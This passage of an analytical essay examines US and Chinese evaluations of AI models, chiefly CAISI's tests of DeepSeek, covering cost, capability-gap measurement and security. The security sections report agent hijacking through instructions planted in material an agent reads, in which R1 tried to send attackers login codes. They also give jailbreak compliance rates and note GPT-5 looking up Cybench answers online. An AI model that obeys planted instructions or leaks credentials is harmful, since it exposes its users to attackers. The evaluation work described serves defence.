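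The leading American developers tend to leave out different things. With major releases, OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish system cards, long documents that report safety tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies choose most of these tests themselves. They say much less about how they trained their models. When DeepSeek published R1's cost in 2025, OpenAI had given no detailed training costs for any of its releases. Even for gpt-oss, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists chip-hours but no dollar cost, number of chips or quantity of training text.

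### Who tests models in China

Chinese institutes have begun to supply some of the safety results that developers omit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested mainly Chinese models. The ministry also promotes the Chinese technology industry, which gives CAICT an interest in good results. CAISI has a similar conflict because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

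Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing and develops its own models, so it competes with some of the developers whose models it evaluates. In July 2025 it published test results for both Chinese and American models. For each kind of risk, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory chose both the tests and the thresholds, and a different yellow line could have made the same scores look more or less alarming.

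Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that describes itself as independent of government, helped the laboratory write the framework behind those tests. In November 2025 it launched a monitoring platform that also covers models from both countries. Because the two organisations collaborate, agreement between their findings is weaker confirmation than agreement between those of unconnected organisations.

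### Prestige abroad and a shortage of chips

Chinese developers gain users and a better reputation when their models look strong. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese open-weight developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. The Chinese government presents releasing models openly as an alternative to American export controls and closed models.

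A strong result can also draw unwanted government attention, so a Chinese developer might prefer to keep it quiet, much as the owners of China's fastest supercomputers stayed off the TOP500. DeepSeek seems to have built V3 with little or no direct state support. After the release, Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, and later reports described travel restrictions on some of the company's executives. In Washington, the House committee cited DeepSeek's progress in its case for tighter chip controls.

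In a 2024 interview, Liang named the American embargo on advanced chips, rather than money, as DeepSeek's main problem. He may have been appealing to Beijing for help, but his account is also plausible, and it is consistent with V3's low cost. A company can train a model on 2,048 chips in two months and still lack the chips to try many alternative designs or to serve millions of users. Meinhardt and colleagues link Chinese developers' preference for efficient designs partly to the export controls, so the shortage may help to explain the low cost. American supporters of the controls can cite Liang's complaint as evidence that they work, while opponents can cite the $5.6 million figure as evidence that they don't.

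## CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a 69-page evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's security results were strong, but its cost result was out of date almost immediately. Lutnick also generalised from tests of one Chinese company's models to "foreign AI".

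### Instructions from Washington

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. When Lutnick created it out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he gave it duties well beyond measurement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI was to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It was also to represent American interests abroad, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Its partners in the department included the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on chips.

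In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The start of its list of duties is much the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

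Such orders determine what a test body studies and some of the questions it asks. CAISI's remit required it to look for Chinese influence in Chinese models, but not for American influence in American ones. The department that oversees CAISI can also cite a weak DeepSeek as proof that its chip controls work. However, the orders did not determine the scores. CAISI could have found DeepSeek cheaper to use or harder to hijack, whereas Team B's verdict was predictable from its membership.

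### Seven models and nineteen benchmarks

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August and was the strongest of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 also came out in August, so the American and Chinese flagships were about the same age. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report, leaving CAISI little chance to test it.

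Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) listed the public ones, including SWE-bench Verified (in which a model fixes software bugs), two tests of general and scientific knowledge, and three mathematics contests. CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, not through the developers' services. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three models. The DeepSeek results therefore do not reflect any filters the company adds to its website and app.

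The main results, from NIST's announcement and Ticong's account, were these:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises), tasks solved | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), tasks solved | 55% | 63% to 67% |
| Relative cost at similar performance, 13 benchmarks | V3.1: 100 | GPT-5-mini: about 65 |
| Relative likelihood of obeying a hijacker | R1-0528: 12 | Frontier models: 1 |
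| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Misleading party narratives, questions in English | V3.1: 5% | 2% to 3% |
| Misleading party narratives, questions in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2% to 3% |

NIST announced that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That percentage is relative to DeepSeek's result. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American score was 22 per cent higher than DeepSeek's, a lead of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 85 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1, a lead of 34 percentage points. iHLS, a security news site, reported that American and DeepSeek models did about equally well in science and general knowledge, and that the American models were slightly ahead in mathematics. One proprietary American model accounted for most of the overall lead, according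 to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score can easily be off by 7 or 8 points, but chance would hardly ever produce a 34-point lead. NIST also disclosed a flaw that favoured the American side. CAISI staff read transcripts of the Cybench runs and found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer online, and none in which R1 or R1-0528 had. Even if each instance was a separate task that CAISI had counted as solved, removing all three would lower GPT-5's score by only 7.5 points.

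### Private tests and the choice of benchmarks

Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open-weight models, called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. One of his objections was that nobody could reproduce the results from CAISI's private benchmarks.

Keeping a benchmark private stops models from memorising its questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results. This matters little for hacking and programming, because DeepSeek also trailed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can run on V3.1's weights. It matters more for the test of party narratives, which CAISI built itself.

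CAISI's choice of benchmarks could have enlarged the American lead, for example by giving more weight to hacking than to science, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead. NIST announced that the best American model won on "almost every" benchmark. That could mean 12 of the 13 performance benchmarks. Two equally good models would each be expected to win about half the time, so to get that result CAISI would have had to run about 24 benchmarks and discard 11 of the American model's 12 losses. The public benchmarks on the list were also common choices in the field.

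Testers outside the US government have also found American models ahead. At the University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. The tests were in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT series was decisively ahead in multimodal reasoning, which combines text with other material such as images. CAISI stressed different skills. A later British result is closer to its cyber finding. In 2026, UK AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a simulated network attack, and it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skill even when new.

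### The 35 per cent saving

NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but the text beneath mentioned only one U.S. model, which cost 35 per cent less than V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. Tom's Hardware then reported that American models in general cost around 35 per cent less to operate.

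CAISI's cost result surprised many people because DeepSeek was famous for low prices, but a model with a low price per token can cost more to use if it needs more tokens. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs three million for a job costs $3, while one that charges $2 and needs only one million costs $2. CAISI counted the full cost of completing its benchmarks, including retries and tool use. Hartford complained that CAISI had alleged a higher cost per token without giving a method, but CAISI was comparing the cost of similar results, which is more useful to a buyer.

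The choice of GPT-5-mini is defensible for the same reason. CAISI matched the two models by performance rather than size, and Daily Security Review reported that CAISI explained this choice and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The result shows that a customer could have bought V3.1's level of performance for less from OpenAI, but not that GPT-5 or Opus 4 was cheaper than DeepSeek.

CAISI compared costs using the prices that developers charge for access over the internet, and DeepSeek had just changed its own. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found that DeepSeek cut these prices by more than 50 per cent with its newest models, with no loss of performance. By CAISI's figures, a set of tasks that cost $100 on DeepSeek's V3.1 would cost $65 on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. At half the price and with the same number of tokens, the DeepSeek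 bill would fall to $50, 23 per cent less than OpenAI's. CAISI's finding was probably correct for the models it tested, but by the time anyone read it, DeepSeek might well have been cheaper. Customers could also run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, at a cost that depended on their hardware and usage.

Later comparisons have mostly favoured DeepSeek on cost. NIST evaluated V4 Pro in 2026 and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reported Artificial Analysis's estimate that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost 3 cents per test, against $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike CAISI's evaluation, the second comparison does not match the models on performance. It sets a budget model against a flagship, which exaggerates DeepSeek's cost advantage.

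### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test how easily AI agents could be hijacked. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools and a task in one of four settings, such as a workplace or a bank, and the tester plants malicious instructions in the material the agent has to read. In earlier work that NIST described, CAISI had used AgentDojo to attack agents running on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had not designed the method around DeepSeek.

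R1-0528 resisted attacks better than the other DeepSeek models, but it was still 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. DeepSeek's failure rates were also high in absolute terms. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send an attacker two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models. If an agent faced five independent attacks of this kind, R1 would try to send the codes at least once 90 per cent of the time, and the American models 18 per cent of the time. An American agent is much safer on these figures, but a careful company would still not let it handle login codes unsupervised.

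A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Promptfoo, a Californian AI security firm, had already reported in January that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaking, according to The Washington Times (2025). Promptfoo has a commercial interest in finding security problems. Huawei does not share that interest, but its Chinese engineers evidently also thought the original model needed strengthening, because Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which it advertised as more resistant to jailbreaks.

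Hartford did not dispute that DeepSeek was easier to jailbreak. He attributed this to lower spending on safety training and argued that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models, which he expected to show the same weakness. He overlooked gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, as a comparison, though elsewhere in his essay he called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures. Ticong gives the American models' compliance rate as between 5 and 12 per cent. If that range includes gpt-oss, Hartford was wrong about it, at least for the technique that CAISI used.

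His request for more open-weight models was still reasonable. The comparison included only one American open-weight model, and NIST announced a single pooled figure for the American side, so readers could not tell whether DeepSeek did badly because it was open, because it was Chinese, or for reasons specific to DeepSeek. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is also open and Chinese, probably resists hijacking better than other open-weight models. This suggests the cause was specific to DeepSeek, since being open or Chinese does not make a model easy to hijack.

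The importance of the jailbreak result depends on who is using the model. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model, including gpt-oss, can remove its safeguards, as NIST recognised in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and so does not need a jailbreak. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on V3.1 has more reason to care, because it cannot rely on the model to refuse when a customer asks for help with a phishing email.

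### The app and the downloaded weights

Hartford accused CAISI of deliberately conflating different ways of using DeepSeek. People who use DeepSeek's app or online service send their prompts to servers in China. Those who download the weights and run them on their own computers send nothing to DeepSeek. If an outside company hosts the model, the user's privacy depends on that company.

CAISI measured how DeepSeek's weights behave, so its security findings apply wherever someone runs them. It did not test the app, which poses a real risk of its own. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had accused the app of sending users' data back to China. Hartford invited readers to run the model locally, watch their network traffic and see that no data left the machine. This is a good test for hidden spying by a model that only produces text. But an agent with access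 to email can follow a planted instruction to send a password to an attacker, even if the model runs on a computer in the user's own office.

Such an attacker need not have any connection with China. A model that is easy to hijack endangers its users whoever made it, which is a different risk from a model that secretly serves Beijing. CAISI's remit included looking for backdoors, and NIST's announcement did not mention finding any. Yet Hartford described a panic online, in which people claimed that the weights were compromised and that China was spying through them. Lutnick had encouraged such claims by posting on X that "allowing our adversaries to control AI" posed serious risks to security. Hartford alleged that CAISI blurred the two risks together on purpose. Nobody has shown this, but NIST could have prevented much of the confusion by stating which risks came from the app and which from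 the weights.

### Counting party narratives

CAISI tested for political bias by asking the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. NIST (2025) explained the scoring when it later evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2. CAISI has a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points for each question, and a model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with. If a question had five talking points and the model agreed with one, it would score 20 per cent on that question.

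NIST announced that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, while the American models scored 2 to 3 per cent. Its score was therefore four to six times as high as theirs in Chinese but only about twice as high in English, a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points. An English-speaking customer who read only the headline would have expected far more propaganda than CAISI found.

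The same score may also understate censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre agrees with no talking points, so under NIST's definition it should score zero, the same as a model that answers fully and honestly. NIST nevertheless labelled its chart of the Kimi K2 results as a measure of censorship. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the share of sensitive questions in Chinese that DeepSeek answered completely fell from 52 per cent with V3 to 30 per cent with R1. R1-0528 evaded questions with stock replies even more often, in English as well as Chinese. On this evidence, DeepSeek's models withheld information much more often than they repeated falsehoods.

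Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 sensitive questions and found that its answers reflected the Chinese Communist Party's line "even in the open-source model", so the app's filters cannot be the only cause. A 2023 Chinese government directive requires developers to teach their models "core socialist values". For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders asked three of China's main chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, and none would give any information about him.

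Results on other countries' affairs are less consistent. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reviewed several European studies of DeepSeek. In an Estonian study, DeepSeek was vague about the killings at Bucha in Ukraine and added unprompted that China had consistently supported peace. In another study, Policy Genome asked DeepSeek seven questions about the war and found its answers largely accurate in English and Ukrainian. Seven questions are too few to outweigh the Estonian result, but together the two studies suggest that the bias depends heavily on topic and wording.

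Hartford objected that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. CAISI could have listed misleading official American claims and counted how often GPT-5 and V3.1 repeated them. Without such a test, its results cannot show that American models are politically neutral. But the objection does not undermine the narrower finding that DeepSeek repeats more of Beijing's claims than American models do, and Hartford accepted that DeepSeek sometimes repeats them.

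### "American AI dominates"

NIST placed Lutnick's statement above the findings in its announcement. He called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report clearly showed that American AI dominated, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was a fair description of the hacking results, but DeepSeek was 12 points behind in programming and roughly level in science and general knowledge. His post on X was more careful, saying that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering".

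Secretary Lutnick then generalised from DeepSeek to all foreign AI, saying the results showed why relying on it was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested no model from Britain, France or Canada, and none from any Chinese company except DeepSeek. Its report judged more cautiously that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. CAISI's researchers also described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. They warned that scores depend on the scaffold, the token budget and chance, and so advised caution about the scores that developers report for themselves. Lutnick's statement included none of these qualifications. The American lead was real, but he framed the results selectively, presenting it as broader and more certain than CAISI had found.

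Some reporters then attributed Lutnick's language to CAISI. MeriTalk's headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, presented his phrase as the report's conclusion. Tom's Hardware changed "almost every benchmark" to "all tests", but noted that DeepSeek's newest model was missing and that other benchmarks might give different results. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) said the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, that phrase appears in Lutnick's remarks and in the list of CAISI's duties.

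The announcement's least supported claim was that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. NIST put it in the opening lines, but the only adoption figure it gave was that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. DeepSeek could have grown that fast and still been far behind, and it may well have had many fewer users than OpenAI. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between competing models, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison. CAISI also reported that developers had shared more modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face than of the models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

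By July 2026 Chinese models accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's customers shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Chinese models' share of all American business use is probably much lower. But many American developers had evidently decided that the risks CAISI described, and the warning Lutnick added, were not reason enough to avoid Chinese models.

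## Eight months or three per cent: measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

In 2026 testers, analysts and journalists estimated how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones, and their answers ranged from 2.7 per cent to nine months. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's new flagship, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Both figures can be right, although the first sounds like a much larger lead, because one measures a gap in time and the other a gap in scores, and they come from different tests of different models.

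### Nine benchmarks in five domains

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model in April 2026. CAISI ran it on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave all the models the same agent scaffold and token budgets. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's estimate of overall ability in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
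|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
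| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Estimated ability | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 scored within 3 points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, and beat the older Opus 4.6 on all three contests. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 33 to 39 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

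The size of the overall lead therefore depends on how much each subject counts. A plain average of the nine benchmarks puts GPT-5.5 14 points ahead. CAISI instead gave equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. This raises the lead to 20 points, because ARC-AGI-2 alone then counts as much as the three mathematics contests together. Equal weighting of domains is easy to defend, since otherwise a tester could shrink the gap by adding more mathematics. But the result still depends on the choice of domains, which included abstract reasoning but not, for example, writing in Chinese.

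### From right and wrong answers to a measure of ability

CAISI did not simply average the scores. It used a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, which CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

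where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.718, whatever the task.

A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Because all tasks share one scale, models can be compared even if they were not all run on exactly the same tests. CAISI applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including the nine above.

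CAISI converted the abilities into points like those of chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 is 1,260 minus 800, or 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), about 14 times as high. What this does to the scores depends on how hard the tasks are:

| V4 solves | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5 should solve | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
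| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% | 43 points |
| 80% | 4 | 56 | 98% | 18 points |
| 96% | 24 | 339 | 99.7% | 4 points |

The same difference in ability can thus produce a score gap of 43 points or 4. A tester who wanted to report near-parity could do so by choosing tasks that are easy for both models.

The formula applies to tasks of equal difficulty, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which narrows the gap. Suppose V4 has a 96 per cent chance of solving each task in the easiest third of a benchmark, a 50 per cent chance in the middle third and a 4 per cent chance in the hardest third. V4 then averages 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 should solve 99.7, 93 and 37 per cent of the tasks in the three groups, for an average of 77 per cent. The gap is 27 points, instead of the 43 it would be if all the tasks were equally difficult. On ARC-AGI-2, where V4 solved 46 per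 cent of the tasks, the actual gap was 33 points.

The method also assumes that an AI model has a single ability that serves it equally well in every subject. But GPT-5.5 led V4 by 39 points in hacking and only 5 on FrontierScience, a bigger difference than one would expect if a single ability lay behind both. The 460-point figure is an average over large and small leads. CAISI chose the one-parameter statistical model because it is simple and predicts scores well. It has explained the method only briefly, and has not said how it handles PortBench, where a program can pass some hidden tests and fail others, although the statistical model allows only success or failure.

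### From ability to months

CAISI measured the gap in time by finding when American developers had released a model about as capable as V4. The nearest match was GPT-5, released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

The statistical uncertainty in this comparison is small. CAISI's margin of error for V4's ability is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points and GPT-5.5 was at 1,260 about eight months later, the American frontier rose by 55 to 60 points a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress.

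The choice of benchmarks matters far more. In December 2025, in an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks it later used to test V4. V4 did better on all four: 90 per cent against 87 on GPQA, 74 against 63 on SWE-bench Verified, 96 against 92 on SMT and 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME. The comparison is rough if CAISI changed its settings between the two evaluations, as it may have done. Even so, V4 can only be level with GPT-5 overall if it did worse on other tests, presumably in hacking, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's table of results for V4 leaves out GPT-5, so it doesn't show which. On the older public benchmarks alone, V4 would have been less than eight months behind.

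The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also distinguishes two ways to measure the gap in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. CAISI's eight months is a backward-looking gap. Such a gap hardly reflects the leader's latest advance, because V4 would have matched a model from the previous August whether GPT-5.5 had scored 900 points or 2,000.

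The forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese models will take to match the leading American model, reflects the latest advance but is a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted trend lines to Epoch AI's index of model ability and found that Chinese models had reached the level American models were at about six months earlier. The same trend lines projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement in April 2026.

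### What DeepSeek claimed for V4

DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months". They also reported that V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5 in an internal test of agent work.

DeepSeek's table of results supports this. It compares six models on 22 benchmarks, and V4 comes first on three, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. Where the table gives scores for both models, V4 beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of 21 benchmarks, GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 11 of 21. DeepSeek included no hacking benchmark and left out ARC-AGI-2, so the table omits two of the areas in which CAISI found V4 weakest.

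CAISI announced that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, and contrasted this with its own finding of an eight-month gap. DeepSeek's scores can be read as showing this parity, but DeepSeek itself had used them to estimate a gap of three to six months, the upper end of which is only two months short of CAISI's figure. CAISI did not mention this estimate, so the contrast made DeepSeek look more boastful than it had been.

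The two organisations tested V4 on two of the same benchmarks. On GPQA, their scores were within half a point of each other. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent for V4 and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, whereas CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. But V4's score was nearly 7 points lower in CAISI's test, and Opus 4.6's only 2. DeepSeek had run V4 in its own scaffold, with up to 500 steps per task, and a common scaffold may have suited V4 less well. Some of the difference could also be chance, since CAISI gives V4's score a margin of nearly 3 points.

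### Three per cent of what?

The figure of 2.7 per cent comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Opus 4.6, had 1,503 Arena points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of 1,464.

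That percentage has no meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, no vote or rank would change, but the American lead would become 8.4 per cent. CAISI's scale has the same property, so scores of 1,260 and 800 don't show that GPT-5.5 is 58 per cent more capable than V4. The difference of 39 points is meaningful, because on the usual chess scale it implies that voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 per cent of the time.

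By that measure the two models were close. But Arena measures which answer people like better, and two models that both answer ordinary questions well will split the votes even if only one of them could break into a protected network. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, yet it listed among its main findings that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". The Next Web (2026) then reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures were differences in scores on other benchmarks, so comparing them with the 2.7 per cent cannot show a trend.

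Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent is a sounder ratio because it comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which a score of zero means a model earned no marks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3 per cent. Measured by marks lost, the gap is larger, since the DeepSeek model lost 14 per cent more than Anthropic's. Robert Lea, the analyst, called the performance comparable. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and The Straits Times noted that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

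Some choices testers make change scores by more than a lead of this size. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt that the developer supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

Lea also reported that the gap had fallen from 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in September. Part of such a fall can come from the benchmark itself, because the score gap shrinks as both sides approach full marks, even if the difference in ability stays the same. In the worked example, it shrinks from 43 points to 4. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because scores in the low eighties still leave room for a better model to score well above its rival. V4.1 Flash had probably caught up on the kind of question used in LiveBench.

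The same models ranked differently on other indexes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave V4.1 Flash 40 points on its index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), and some other Chinese models scored higher there. By November the best American model on that index had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported. A journalist could have reported that as an American lead of 38 per cent, only weeks after the 3 per cent figure. But both countries had released newer models by then, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do badly, including one of how often a model makes things up. The jump from 3 to 38 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much Chinese developers had slipped.

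China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with Bloomberg's 3 per cent and repeated Stanford's 2.7 per cent without explaining that they came from different scales. But the state-run newspaper also reported weaknesses. It quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, who thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. CAISI's results for V4 show much the same pattern. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

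### Seven months, four months and nine

Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's data give the same gap as a percentage or in months. At the end of 2025, the top American model in its table, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0 points and the top Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The lead of 8.7 points is 6 per cent of the Chinese score, which is as meaningless as the Arena percentage. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months. The estimate is rough, since the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max alone runs from 140 to 153.

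A later result from Epoch AI suggests a much smaller gap. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months. But the average score gap was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right because the lag measures how long ago closed models reached the scores that open models have now. If closed models have just improved sharply, an open model may match a four-month-old closed model and still score far below the newest one.

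Epoch likened those 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had found about the same distance between V4, which it placed level with GPT-5, and the best American model. So Epoch's four-month gap and CAISI's eight-month gap may reflect nearly the same difference in ability. Epoch's figure supports CAISI's finding only loosely, because it is an average over several models, but Epoch is outside government and chose its own benchmarks.

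The highest estimate, nine months, was a forecast. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and that the gap could grow to as much as nine because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware did not say who had calculated the nine-month figure. It also cited Epoch's estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

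| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
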